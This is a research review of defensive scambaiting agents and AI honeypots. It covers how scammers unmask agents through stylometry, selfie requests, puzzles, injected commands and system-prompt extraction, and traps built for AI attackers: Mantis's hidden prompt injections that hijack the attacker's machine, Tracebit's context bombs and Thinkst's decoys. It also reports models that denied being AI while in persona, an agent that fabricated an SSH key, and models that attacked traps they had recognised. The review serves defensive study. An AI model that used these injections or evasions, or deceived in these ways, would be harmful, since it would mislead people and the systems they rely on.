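In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave current models a single text and simply asked whether a human or an AI wrote it. Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97 per cent of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. On a smaller sample, accuracy rose from 55 per cent for GPT-4o in 2024 to 94 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.1 Sol classified documents for less than three cents each.

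The models cited hedged claims as signs of AI prose. They could also tell the leading companies' models apart, partly by punctuation. Claude puts spaces around its dashes, and GPT omits the comma before the last item in a list. A scammer could use these punctuation habits to recognise a defensive product built on a particular model in writing, but not over the phone.

The documents averaged 751 words, however, and were essays, news, fiction and similar texts. A chat message may have twenty words. Accuracy also depends on which model the defender uses. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports over 90 per cent accuracy from style features alone for most models, but only 79 per cent for the open model GPT-OSS 120B.

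*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test for conversation. It used the same 557 games as *HAL*. Each judge read two transcripts, one with a human and one with a program, and had to decide which was which. Some of the programs had a persona prompt describing an introverted, nerdy student.

| Judge | All pairs | Program without persona | Program with persona |
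|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 89% | little difference | little difference |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| People in the original chats | 55% | 69% | 40% |

With a persona, the program seemed more human to people than the actual humans did. The persona did not fool GPTZero, because GPTZero relies on how predictable the words are, which a change of character barely affects. But on ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that answers by fixed rules, GPTZero was right only 59 per cent of the time, while both language models were always right. An agent built on templates, like PANACEA, might therefore pass a detector that catches newer agents.

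A scammer has only one conversation to judge, with no second one for comparison. GPTZero's accuracy fell to 77 per cent when it had to classify single conversations. Longer conversations were not consistently easier for any of the judges. The programs tested were also older than the judges, and the newest was GPT-4.5, so the figures may overstate how well the detectors would perform against newer programs.

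People may still be better than software at detecting automated agents on the telephone. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified 73 per cent of spoken dialogues correctly. Nine AI judges averaged 45 per cent, and the best reached 63 per cent.

### Simulated victims in Bot Wars

None of these tests involved a scam, but *Bot Wars Evolved* (Basta, Atkins and Kaafar, 2025) simulated scams by having language models play both sides. The researchers were at Macquarie University, where Apate.ai originated. They generated 100 dialogues for each combination of four victim models, two scammer models and four types of scam, 3,200 in all. They compared these with 338 transcripts of human scambaiters on YouTube, totalling 179 hours.

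Human scambaiters' replies were typically 15 to 30 words long. GPT-4 came closest to this length, and Mixtral was furthest from it. According to the paper's scoring formula, most of Mixtral's replies were longer than 45 words, although it was instructed to write no more than 30. The replies differed more in content than in length. The ranges below cover the different scams and scammer models.

| Victim played by | Dialogues that gave a name | Dialogues in which the victim revealed financial details |
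|---|---|---|
| Human scambaiters | 65–98% | 14–32% |
| GPT-4 | 20–90% | 30–60% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0–40% | 0–8% |
| DeepSeek | 20–100% | 30–83% |
| Mixtral | 40–83% | 17–64% |

GPT-3.5 refused almost everything and seldom had a name, age or gender. GPT-4 and DeepSeek gave out financial details, presumably invented, more readily than most of the people did. Either extreme could make a scammer suspicious. But the percentages are rough. They seem to describe small samples rather than all 100 dialogues per combination, since many are multiples of 10 and others fit only totals such as 6, 12 or 23.

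The human transcripts are also flawed, because they come from scambaiters rather than victims. Scambaiters perform for an audience, know that they are talking to a criminal and have no savings at stake. Basta and colleagues acknowledge that scambaiters are not typical victims, but call the data representative because the ages and genders resemble official Australian figures. However, more than half of the transcripts for every type of scam gave no age.

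Simulation can show whether a model keeps to its role, repeats itself or gives away too much, but not whether a scammer would believe the model. The simulated scammers had no money to gain and no other victims to move on to. GPT-4, which was also one of the models being scored, gave the simulated victims almost perfect scores for naturalness. Conversations were limited to 50 turns, so their natural length is unknown, and written dialogue leaves out the voice, which matters a great deal in a phone scam.

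### Why an accurate test can mislead the scammer

Pagan et al. and Hager et al. measured accuracy on equal numbers of humans and programs. A scammer's contacts are unlikely to be so evenly divided. Suppose that of 1,000 contacts, 50 (5 per cent) are defensive agents and 950 are people, and that a test correctly identifies 80 per cent of each group.

The test correctly flags 40 of the agents and wrongly flags 190 of the people, so only about 17 per cent of the 230 flagged contacts are agents. If the scammer hangs up on everyone the test flags, he avoids 40 wasted conversations but loses 190 real victims, a fifth of the total.

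The result depends heavily on the share of contacts that are agents. At 20 per cent, half of the flagged contacts would be agents, and at 50 per cent, four fifths would be. The share varies with how the scammer finds his targets. Telephone companies divert suspicious callers to Apate's agents, so a scammer whose number is under suspicion may be talking mostly to agents, while one who uses a new number may reach hardly any.

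False alarms matter more to a scammer than missed agents. If 5 per cent of his correspondents are agents and his test catches 80 per cent of them, at least half of his flags will be correct only if he wrongly flags no more than about 4 per cent of people. The error rate of one in 9,687 that Desai and colleagues measured would make nearly all of his flags correct, if it held for short messages.

Detection from writing style probably would not be reliable for all of a scammer's victims. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the text, the strongest models in one study labelled the text AI-written about 80 per cent of the time. A real victim who lets an assistant tidy her emails would therefore often look like an agent. The scammer can reduce his errors by updating his suspicion over many turns instead of relying on one judgement, or by asking a direct test question.

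### What defenders can repair

In the *Inverse Turing Bench* games, a persona prompt pushed human judges' accuracy below chance, but Pagan and colleagues found that describing the user made replies no harder to detect, and sometimes easier. The results probably differ because Pagan and colleagues used a trained classifier as the judge. A persona changes what a human reader notices, such as slang and attitude, but not the statistical patterns that a classifier picks up. It should therefore work well against a scammer who relies on his own judgment but badly against one who uses a detector.

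Examples of real writing helped more than descriptions. Including ten of a user's earlier replies in the prompt reduced the classifier's accuracy by roughly 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding related posts by the same user reduced it by another 2 to 10. Margaret has no earlier posts, so her operator would have to write some or copy them from a real person.

Pagan and colleagues fine-tuned their models, training them further on users' real messages. This tended to make the models that had been easiest to detect harder to detect, but it made several of the raw models easier to detect. Hasan and colleagues instead fine-tuned a model towards dialogues that scored well on their set of human-like traits. People who chatted with two simulated patients at a time favoured the fine-tuned model in 62 per cent of comparisons, against 54 per cent for the same model without this training.

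Shorter replies address the trait that had the largest weight in *HAL* and give a detector less text to analyse. They are not enough by themselves, because the classifier in Pagan and colleagues' study still detected one-sentence replies.

Defenders can also generate several replies and send the most human-looking one. Choosing from 20 candidates typically lowered the classifier's accuracy by another 5 to 10 points. But the chosen replies were less like what the real user had said. On Reddit, the median similarity in meaning fell from 0.25 to 0.19, where 1 is a perfect match. An agent meant to obtain an account number has to follow the conversation as well as sound human, and its operator would have to pay to generate 20 replies for every one sent.

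### Tone in long conversations

A persona that is convincing at first can fade over a long conversation. Reani and colleagues gave three models a sarcastic or a cold character and had each answer 100 scripted conversations of 100 turns. The cold characters grew warmer in all three models, by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on the seven-point scale for empathic language. Sarcasm faded much more than coldness in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, where negative emotion fell by almost three points, but hardly at all in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Scams are usually about money, and the drift was stronger in conversations about finance, medicine and mental health than in those about entertainment.

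Newer models drift as well. Leins and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play students with ADHD in conversations of 28 turns, 14 of them by the student. The same four models rated the visible symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without any correction, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Some of the drop may be natural, since a real student might also show fewer symptoms as the conversation goes on, and the study had no human comparison.

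Repeating the full persona during the conversation slowed the decline by 35 to 38 per cent, and a short reminder slowed it by 22 to 27 per cent. The best method used a second model to compare recent behaviour with the starting point and write a specific correction. It slowed the decline by 87 per cent, but only from the eighth turn onwards, when corrections could begin. The median score still fell by 6.9 points over the whole conversation. The defender also has to pay for extra model calls every few turns.

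Cutting or summarising the conversation may not undo drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined 23 models in long programming sessions and found that summarising the history did not reliably undo drift, although a single well-placed instruction largely did. Those models drifted away from their usual assistant manner, whereas a defensive agent is more likely to drift back into it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) also found drift away from that manner, mostly in conversations about therapy and philosophy, while programming conversations stayed stable. The emotional pressure of a scam is closer to therapy than to programming, so a defensive agent might drift either towards the assistant manner or away from it.

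Defenders are safest choosing a persona whose manner is already close to the model's own. A kind, patient persona can grow a little warmer without attracting attention. A suspicious, irritable or frightened one is harder to sustain. For example, a frightened woman who believes thieves have access to her bank account should not become calmer and more helpful with every message.

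## Test questions and demands for proof

A scammer who doubts that Margaret is a person can test her instead of waiting for her tone to slip. He can ask for a photograph, phone her, or ask what she had for breakfast. Such a test works if a person can pass it easily and a program cannot.

Asking for a selfie or a video call exposes an agent that can't provide one. Questions about the weather or the time of day expose an agent that doesn't know where its persona lives. Using a word that only members of a group understand shows whether the other side belongs to that group. A language model may follow an instruction hidden in an ordinary message, which a person would ignore. These tests are also risky for the scammer, because a real victim may find it odd to be asked to prove she is a person.

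### What scammers asked CHATTERBOX

Spokoyny and colleagues at the University of California San Diego built CHATTERBOX to study scams in which a stranger befriends or courts the victim for weeks before mentioning an investment. The system ran 37 personas with accounts on the social networks Truth Social and Bluesky, which liked and reposted popular content and waited for strangers to write. If a scammer wanted to move to a private messaging app, the persona could continue the conversation on WhatsApp.

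Between 7 July and 25 August 2025, 4,725 scammer accounts made contact, and the system engaged 568 of them. Conversations that reached ten turns averaged 44 messages over nearly eight days. The longest had 487 messages, and one lasted 46 days.

Most conversations contained questions that tested whether the persona was real. Some scammers remarked that the platform was full of fakes and asked outright whether they were talking to a real person. Others said they wanted to see who was there. Spokoyny and colleagues give no count of these questions, and they would be hard to count because a question like "Still at work?" can be a test or small talk.

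Scammers asked for a selfie in 20.1 per cent of conversations, and the persona sent a picture in 9.4 per cent, so more than half of the scammers who asked never got one. This was mostly by design, because CHATTERBOX sent pictures only on WhatsApp and 44 per cent of requests came on the other two platforms. On WhatsApp, it met 83.7 per cent of requests. Spokoyny and colleagues infer that scammers often save personal requests for a private channel. However, conversations that moved to WhatsApp were also about three times as long as the others, which gave scammers more time to ask.

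### Selfies, clocks and excuses

The researchers made the selfies from real amateur snapshots. They masked the face in each one and had an image model fill in an invented face, leaving the real room and lighting unchanged. A second model then produced the same invented face in other poses. The researchers checked the results by eye and compressed the files so they looked like phone pictures. Each persona had four selfies, which is enough for a scammer who wants to see a face but not for one who wants a particular gesture. CHATTERBOX could not supply voice messages, videos or screenshots.

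Questions about daily life also revealed that the personas could not keep track of time. A language model has no clock, and in early trials personas wished scammers good morning in the evening, discussed weekend plans in the middle of the week and ignored silences of several days. The researchers fixed this by stamping every message with the persona's local time and adding the current time before each reply. They also gave the personas office hours and mealtimes and instructed them to apologise after a long gap.

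When the system could not comply, the persona made an excuse, such as that the upload kept failing, she had deleted the app to save space, or she had forgotten her password. Such excuses suit someone who is not good with phones. They can also be useful, because a scammer who is told that his preferred payment method "doesn't work" may offer another. But excuses become less believable as they add up, and a scammer may well get suspicious if a persona's camera and microphone fail and she also forgets things, all in the same week.

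Nigerian scammers use the word "alaye" to recognise each other, so that they don't waste time on fellow fraudsters. When the word came up, the persona said it didn't know it and asked what it meant. Spokoyny and colleagues describe this reply as gullible, but it was the right answer. Most genuine victims wouldn't know the word either, so a model that showed it did would have failed the test.

Early versions sometimes raised suspicion without being tested. They ran on OpenAI models and Llama 3, which often refused to share personal details and wrote such long replies that some scammers asked whether they were talking to an AI. At first the team had a person choose the best of several replies. For the deployment, the team used DeepSeek-V3 and then Kimi K2, which followed the persona's instructions more closely.

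The study does not show how often the answers convinced scammers, or how many scammers left because they had recognised a program. It also leaves out conversations of fewer than ten turns, where early recognition would show. A person also supervised the program, approving the first ten interactions with every scammer, checking again after every ten further messages, and confirming each selfie before it went out.

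A scammer who recognised the agent early would probably not reveal payment details, because these come late in such scams. A cryptocurrency address appeared in 2.9 per cent of conversations and a CashApp account in 3.7 per cent, typically after 70 messages or more. ScamChatBot needed only about seven exchanges to obtain payment details, but the scammers it talked to wanted a quick fee. A scammer who spends weeks on a victim has far more opportunities to test her before revealing payment details.

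### Whether people can tell by asking

Researchers can use experiments to count failures that a field study misses. After earlier Turing tests with one partner at a time, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of UC San Diego had judges talk to one person and one program at once, and published their first results from this version in 2025. According to Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, they recruited 126 students and 158 online participants for five-minute conversations, and later 205 more people for fifteen-minute ones.

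The table compares these results with two older tests, in which judges saw one partner at a time, and with a newer test in Finnish. The oldest figures come from *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), which describes a public online game. The GPT-4 figures come from Jones and Bergen's earlier work, as summarised in *Who are you?* (2026).

| Test | Program | Judges took the program for human | Judges took the person for human |
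|---|---|---|---|
| Public online game, 2023 | Language models | 40% | 73% |
| One partner at a time | GPT-4, best prompt | 49.7% | 66% |
| Two partners, 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| Two partners, 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| Two partners, 15 minutes | GPT-5 with persona | 59% | 41% |
| Two partners, in Finnish, 2026 | ChatGPT 5.2 | 44% (8% undecided) | 47% |

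The drop from 73 to 59 per cent may not be due to longer questioning, because the model changed as well. Llama 3.1, which took part in both experiments with the same persona, fooled judges 56 per cent of the time in each, even though one gave them ten more minutes.

Most judges made small talk about daily activities, opinions and feelings. They took typos, gaps in knowledge and a direct manner as signs of a person, but a persona prompt can supply all of these. The students did slightly better than the online participants. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* suggests that this was because they could draw on shared experience, such as details of the campus. A scammer on another continent seldom has that advantage. He can look up the weather in Margaret's town, but he won't notice if she names a supermarket that closed years ago.

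In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to do worse in Finnish because it has less Finnish training data and spoken Finnish differs markedly from written Finnish. In May 2026, 36 people each questioned another participant and ChatGPT 5.2, and their final verdicts were no better than chance.

The judges also gave a verdict and a reason after each question, 178 in all, and the researchers sorted these by what the judge had relied on. The score is the number of correct verdicts minus the number of wrong ones, divided by all verdicts including undecided ones. A score of 0 is what chance would produce, and a score of 1 means every verdict was correct.

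| What the judge relied on | Verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Language, such as slang and typos | 58 | −0.35 |
| A personal self, such as memories and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
| Known abilities and limits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Physical surroundings and bodily experience | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Slang badly misled the judges, who took it as proof that they were talking to a person, although the model could use it too. Looking for the known limits of language models worked best, but that result is based on only 24 verdicts and may be due to chance (p = 0.059). The categories are also rough, since the two researchers initially disagreed about how to categorise 39 per cent of the verdicts.

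This experiment removed cues that a scammer would have. Both answers appeared on the screen at the same moment, and the software instructed the model to write about as many words as the human had. A scammer can see how long a defensive agent takes to reply, and the agent has no human answer whose length it can match.

### Puzzles and embedded instructions

*Bot or Human?* (2023) presents FLAIR, a method for telling bots from people with a single question. Some of its questions are easy for people and hard for bots, and others are the reverse. Counting the letters in a word used to be a good example of the first kind, because language models process text as tokens and have no direct access to the letters inside a word.

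Gressel, Pankajakshan and Mirsky (2024), in *Are You Human?*, tested tasks that were easy for people and hard for the models then available. People succeeded 78 per cent of the time and models 22 per cent. The researchers also found that many of their human participants were using language models to do the tasks.

Today's leading models handle letter counting and similar puzzles well because they can work through a word step by step before answering. A defender who saves money by using a small model that doesn't do this may still be detected. But even in 2024, a scammer who dropped everyone who failed such puzzles would have lost about a fifth of his real victims.

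Questions that are hard for people, by contrast, expose an agent more clearly as models improve. If a scammer asks Margaret to multiply two six-digit numbers, a better model is more likely to answer correctly, so the agent has to avoid showing that it can. CHATTERBOX's instructions prohibited answering trivia questions, which protects a persona in the same way as not knowing "alaye".

Gressel and colleagues also used prompt injection as a test, much as Palisade's honeypot did. The scammer's message contains a request that makes no sense in the conversation, and a model that complies stops playing its role.

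Forcing the model's output into a fixed format, as CHATTERBOX did, stops it from adding comments or writing both sides of the conversation. This offers less protection against commands from the scammer, because a reply that obeys them can still fit the format. A person or a second model could check each reply before it is sent, at extra cost. Scammers also take a risk by using such commands, since a strange command in the middle of a tender conversation may alarm a real victim.

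### Doubts over a week

A scammer may believe in the persona at first and become suspicious later. What happens then depends partly on how much he already trusts it. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied the reverse situation, in which a program played the scammer.

Researchers told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. The 22 who finished each chatted on WhatsApp for seven days with two partners, without knowing that one was a program running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Other software added typos and delays, summarised each day's conversation so that the program could remember it, and restarted the chat after long silences.

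The volunteers trusted the program more than the human partner (p = 0.007). On the last day each partner recommended a harmless app, and 46 per cent of volunteers complied with the program's request and 18 per cent with the human's. Some volunteers had doubts, usually because their partner knew so much. One asked whether the partner was using AI to write his answers, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. When the program forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself a second time, it apologised for being forgetful and the conversation continued.

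After the researchers revealed that one partner was a program, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly said which. Guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so there must have been real clues. Gressel and colleagues attribute the result to hindsight bias, which may explain why the clues suddenly seemed obvious, but not why so many volunteers were right. Before the reveal, the volunteers had no reason to look for clues. Being able to compare the two partners also made the choice easier. A scammer who has heard of defensive agents has a reason to look, and he can compare Margaret with his other victims.

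Asking "Are you an AI?" reveals little. Gressel and colleagues put five versions of the question to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, 20 times each, after instructing the models to stay in character. No model admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 attempts. Gressel and colleagues want stronger disclosure requirements, which would help people expose automated scammers. But if providers enforced these requirements without exceptions, scammers could use the same question to expose any defensive agent that uses a commercial model.

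Scammers may ask personal questions to assess a target rather than to test whether it is a bot. The researchers also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of them victims of trafficking. One described having to learn a target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies and daily schedule in the first few conversations, so that the scam team could decide whether to continue. A persona therefore needs these details ready even if nobody suspects it is automated.

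The interviews also suggest that an agent might meet a demand for live video by using face-swapping software, as scam operations routinely do in short "verification" calls with their victims. However, a live call leaves no time for a person to approve each reply.

### Checks outside the conversation

Telephone scammers also run checks that an agent cannot pass through good conversation alone. For *Beyond the Prank*, Alsyefi, Edwards and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who bait technical support scammers. These scammers typically claim that the victim's computer has a virus and ask for remote access to it. The researchers also had to guard against impostors, so they hid the exact topic from 146 applicants and rejected those who claimed to bait scammers on every channel listed, from phone calls to dating apps.

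According to the scambaiters, some call centres ignore calls from internet phone services such as Google Voice. Others ask for a code shown in the fake virus warning on a victim's screen. Someone who found the call centre's phone number on a forum won't have this code. Scammers may also ask for a ZIP code and hang up if it doesn't match the caller's phone number.

Once connected to a target's computer, scammers look for signs of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that scambaiters use to protect their real one. Even a missing webcam can make them suspicious, so one participant installed a fake webcam that shows a looped video of a notepad. Scammers who send a victim to withdraw cash may want proof of the trip, so one scambaiter plays car horns in the background, and another pretends to be a shop assistant selling gift cards.

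Voices can also give scambaiters away. One participant said scammers quickly distrust voice changers that crackle, and that too many scambaiters use the same old lady's voice. Another said scammers recognise Lenny very quickly. That supports the suspicion that far more than 5 per cent of callers recognise him, but it is one person's impression. Several participants believed scammers learn from scambaiting videos on YouTube.

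These are the scambaiters' own accounts, and nobody interviewed the scammers. When a call ends after a question about a ZIP code, the scambaiter can only guess why. The checks also look for anyone who is not a genuine victim, so a human scambaiter can fail them as easily as an automated agent.

Defenders can prepare for much of this. Software can match a persona's ZIP code to its phone number, and scambaiters already share virtual machines with the telltale signs removed. The code on the warning is harder to supply, because an agent has to find the scam page before it calls. Agents that answer incoming calls, as Apate's do, avoid that check because the scammer chose whom to call.

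A honeypot that fails a check may still get calls from other scammers. One scambaiter said that call centres keep even bad numbers because they want to sell long lists to other call centres.

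## How adversaries work out what a provocation is for

A scammer who decides that the persona Margaret is a program can just hang up. If he also wants to beat the next persona, or to feed this one false details, he has to work out what her operator wants. A provocation only works if he reacts to it, so the reaction the operator hopes for is the best clue to its purpose.

### Four kinds of reaction

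| Provocation | Reaction the defender wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A question or excuse that calls for payment details | The scammer names an account | ScamChatBot's failed payments |
| A link or file | The scammer opens it, and his device gives away its network address and rough location | PANACEA's tracking links |
| Deliberate frustration | The scammer repeats himself, loses time or departs from his script | Margaret's swapped digits |
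| Text planted for a program | An attacking AI agent obeys it, touches a decoy or stops | Palisade's planted instructions |

The purpose of a link is probably the easiest to recognize. Few victims answer a demand for money by sending a link, and a scammer can inspect one without opening it or open it on a computer that hides his location. Attempts to frustrate him are harder to recognize because real people also mishear numbers and lose their glasses. Some of Lenny's callers took his repetitions for dementia. A provocation can also have two purposes. When Margaret swaps two digits, she wastes the scammer's time and gets him to confirm the account number.

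### From a repeated move to a goal

The adversary first notices that a move recurs. One report of a failed payment means little, but if a retired bookkeeper, a student and a farmer all report one and then make the same request, they may share a script. He should compare what the moves achieve rather than how they are worded, since a language model can phrase the same request in many ways.

The adversary then varies his replies. He complies with one persona, refuses another and offers something else to a third, noting which replies make a persona drop the subject and which make it persist. Finally, he asks which goal would explain that pattern.

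In an invented example, 200 apparent victims have agreed to pay a fraud operation, and ten of them are defensive agents. Whenever an agent gets an account to pay into, it reports that the payment failed and asks for another. Payments also fail for one in ten real victims. A quarter of those victims ask for another account, while the rest try again, phone their bank or give up. Of those who ask, one in ten report a second failure and ask for a third account.

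| What the correspondent has done | Real victims | Agents | Share that are agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed to pay | 190 | 10 | 5% |
| Reported a failed payment | 19 | 10 | 34% |
| Asked for a second account | about 5 | 10 | 68% |
| Reported another failure and asked for a third account | about 0.5 | 10 | 95% |

Each step multiplies the odds that the correspondent is an agent by a / p, where a is the share of agents that take the step and p is the share of real victims who do. The factor is ten for the first failure, four for the first request and ten for the second round.

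The scammer now has good reason to think he is talking to an agent, but it could be there to waste his time or to collect accounts. Sending different replies helps him tell which.

| Scammer's reply | Agent built to waste time | Agent built to collect accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a new account | Comes up with any new delay | Reports a failure and asks for another |
| Insists on the first account | Struggles with it for as long as he likes | Soon reports that it failed again and asks for another |
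| Asks for gift cards instead | Sets off for the shop | Steers back to bank accounts |
| Refuses to give any more accounts | Goes on chatting | Asks several more times, then loses interest |

In the example, the personas behave as in the right-hand column every time, so the scammer concludes that the defender is after accounts. He can then stop supplying them or supply other people's. If a bank blocks an account that he mentioned in only one conversation, that would support his conclusion. The bank could disguise the connection by delaying some blocks, but those accounts could then keep receiving real victims' money.

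Asking for a third account less often does little to hide the agents. If they asked only one time in five, on average two agents and about half a real victim would ask, so 81 per cent of those asking would still be agents, and the defender would have given up four fifths of the third accounts. The defender would do better to stop after the second account, when about a third of the correspondents are still real victims.

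Real scammers have been slower than this one, typically spending about an hour with ScamChatBot, which used the same excuse. Many probably met the excuse only once, so they had no pattern to notice. A call centre whose staff compared their conversations would be better placed to notice one, although every test conversation takes time that the staff could spend on victims.

Software could do much of the comparing. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) models attackers who use language models to send probes, refine them and judge the answers. The paper covers attacks on AI agents in general, but attackers could use the same approach to test many personas at once.

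### The system prompt as a shortcut

An adversary can skip the experiments if he can use a prompt injection to get the model to repeat, summarise or translate its system prompt, which usually states the goal in plain words. The answer may be incomplete or invented, since a model can produce plausible instructions that it never received. The instructions are more likely to be real if several personas give much the same version.

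How much an adversary can learn from an agent's prompt depends on where the defender keeps the strategy. If the whole strategy is in the system prompt, an adversary who obtains the prompt can learn all of it. Puppeteer keeps its strategy in separate software, so its prompt would reveal the current request but not the rule about 12 fruitless turns. PANACEA's replies came from templates, so it had no such prompt to disclose.

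The defender can also block any reply that repeats a long passage from the prompt, although a simple filter would miss a paraphrase or translation. It is unknown how often extraction would succeed against a scambaiting agent.

### Traps for AI attackers

An attacking AI agent reads whatever comes back from the systems it explores, so a defender can plant a provocation in a file, a web page or a login message. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presented Mantis, one of the first systems to do this. Mantis runs decoy services that are easy to break into, such as a file server that accepts anonymous logins. After a break-in, it adds a prompt injection to the server's reply and uses control codes to hide the text from a person at a terminal.

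In the text, the defender congratulates the attacker and presents a command as the last step of the break-in. The researchers found that this worked better than a blunt order to ignore earlier instructions. Depending on the version, the command either gives the defender control of the attacker's computer or sends the attacker into an endless tree of fake folders.

Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis on attackers running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, using three easy practice machines. Without Mantis, the attackers succeeded in 58 of 60 runs. The researchers report that the defence worked more than 95 per cent of the time, but their detailed results add up to 224 of 240 runs, or 93 per cent. They did not test attackers who knew about Mantis, and they concede that such attackers could avoid the published decoys or filter out the known phrases, although Mantis picks its phrases at random from a pool.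 The results are also dated, because developers increasingly train models to resist prompt injection, as *Say Shibboleth* (2026) points out.

In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) relied mainly on false information, and only one of their 15 techniques requires prompt injection. A planted note may state that the machine has no vulnerabilities, or three files may refer the attacker to one another in a circle. The researchers planted these texts in 17 kinds of places, including log files and web pages, and tested them on three attack programs running on four models. The texts had the intended effect 55 to 68 per cent of the time, depending on the model, but false information counted as successful if it merely ended up in the attacker's notes. Adding prompt injection helped a few techniques but generally reduced success, often because the model recognised the manipulation.

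In a full test, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues planted ten texts on each of 11 practice machines, and the attacker failed to break into any of them. The defence can account for at most seven of these failures, because the attacker had never broken into the other four machines even without it.

The security company Tracebit hid "context bombs", short texts that make an attacking model refuse to continue, in a decoy password store. It chose topics that the model's safeguards cover, such as dangerous biology for leading Western models. *Context Bombs* (2026) reports 152 runs in which five models attacked a test account in Amazon's cloud. With the context bombs in place, the share of runs in which the attacker gained full administrator rights fell from 57 to 5 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest attacker, it fell from 93 per cent to zero.

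The maker ran these tests itself, and the attackers had no warning. Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, notes that the method works only on models with guardrails, and he expects more attackers to use models without them. A reader of his blog predicted that attackers would find the interruptions in their logs and add filters. Tracebit has published its texts, which makes such filters easier to build.

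Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) extended the term "context bomb" to traps that mislead attackers without triggering a refusal. Tracebit tested nine of them on seven models in 773 runs. One was a fake security report that described real targets as decoys. With this report alone, four of the models reached an objective in 2 of 40 runs, compared with 39 of 40 without it. With all nine traps, the seven models succeeded in 13 of 70 runs, compared with 70 of 71 without them. OpenAI's Astra succeeded in eight of its ten runs, accounting for most of the 13 successes, and Tracebit found more capable models harder to deceive. Tracebit mentions no attackers who knew about these traps.

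Agent Provocateur, which the security company Thinkst introduced in September 2026, uses a decoy web server that offers visiting AI agents help with their objective and asks them questions, such as what they plan to do next and which username they are running under. The server imitates a language model but doesn't use one.

Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) reports that agents fell for its decoys 100 per cent of the time in the company's own tests. It does not give the number of runs or describe any test on forewarned attackers. When Agent Provocateur asked one agent for its SSH key, the agent made one up. The contact is still good evidence of an intruder, but the answers are less useful for attribution, because an invented key can look real until someone checks it.

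### Attackers who know about the traps

Among the makers of these traps, only Ayzenshteyn and colleagues report tests on attackers that had learned how the traps worked. They prepared a GPT-4o attacker in several ways and gave it a mix of planted and harmless texts.

| Attacker's preparation | Traps that still worked | Harmless texts wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | not measured |
| Relevant excerpts from the paper | 78% | 9% |
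| Examples of similar traps | 74% | 8% |
| Instructions to avoid the traps | 1% | 94% |
| Further training on 2,000 examples | 11% | 49% |
| Majority vote of several detectors | 14% | 25% |

Reading about the traps barely helped. Instructions to avoid them worked almost perfectly, but they also made the attacker reject nearly everything else it needed. The majority vote was the best compromise. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues argue that this attacker would fail eventually, since the probability of falling for at least one of ten traps is

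1 − (1 − 0.142)¹⁰ = 0.78

This assumes that each trap succeeds or fails independently of the others. If the detectors recognise a whole type of trap, ten traps of that type may work little better than one.

Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) found in *Rouxii* that knowledge helped much more. They ran the same AI attacker with and without an explanation of the telltale signs of three widely used honeypots. The informed version also received a rule for classifying what it found. Correct identification rose from 19 to 97 per cent. The signs were present about equally often in both conditions, but the uninformed models mostly failed to connect them with a honeypot.

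The headline figure is inflated because most of the honeypots imitated industrial equipment, and the test network had no real equipment of that kind. A model could have classified all of these devices correctly by calling every one a honeypot. The SSH servers are a fairer test because some of them were real. For these servers, correct identification rose from 68 to 98 per cent, and false alarms fell from 7 in 142 to 1 in 142.

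The two studies probably disagree because their attackers had to recognise different things. Every installation of a standard honeypot shows the same signs, such as an identical answer to every request. The texts in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* varied in wording and resembled ordinary notes. The attackers in *Rouxii* also ran on newer models that reason before answering.

Knowing only that there may be traps somewhere can leave an attacker worse off. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) reports an earlier Tracebit finding that AI attackers were significantly less likely to do the worst damage if their instructions warned of deception. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study that found a similar effect in people. Among 130 professional security testers, those who had heard that there might be decoys made less progress, even when they could not identify the decoys. According to Tracebit, OpenAI recommended decoy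 credentials at the Black Hat security conference in 2026 because doubt about whether a credential is safe to use slows an attacker down.

Cox thought defenders could not use such warnings because they don't write the attacker's instructions. Tracebit later got around this by putting the warning in a fake security report that the attacker would read.

Suspicion does not always lead to caution. For *Honeyquest for LLMs* (2026), Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai showed 21 models 174 snapshots of file listings, web traffic and similar data. They collected 10,962 decisions and compared them with those of 47 human security testers from an earlier study. According to the company's summary, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), the models took the bait 78.5 per cent of the time and the humans 37 per cent. When models noted in their reasoning that something was a trap, they attacked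 it anyway in 73 per cent of cases. Models that identified traps more often were no better at avoiding them.

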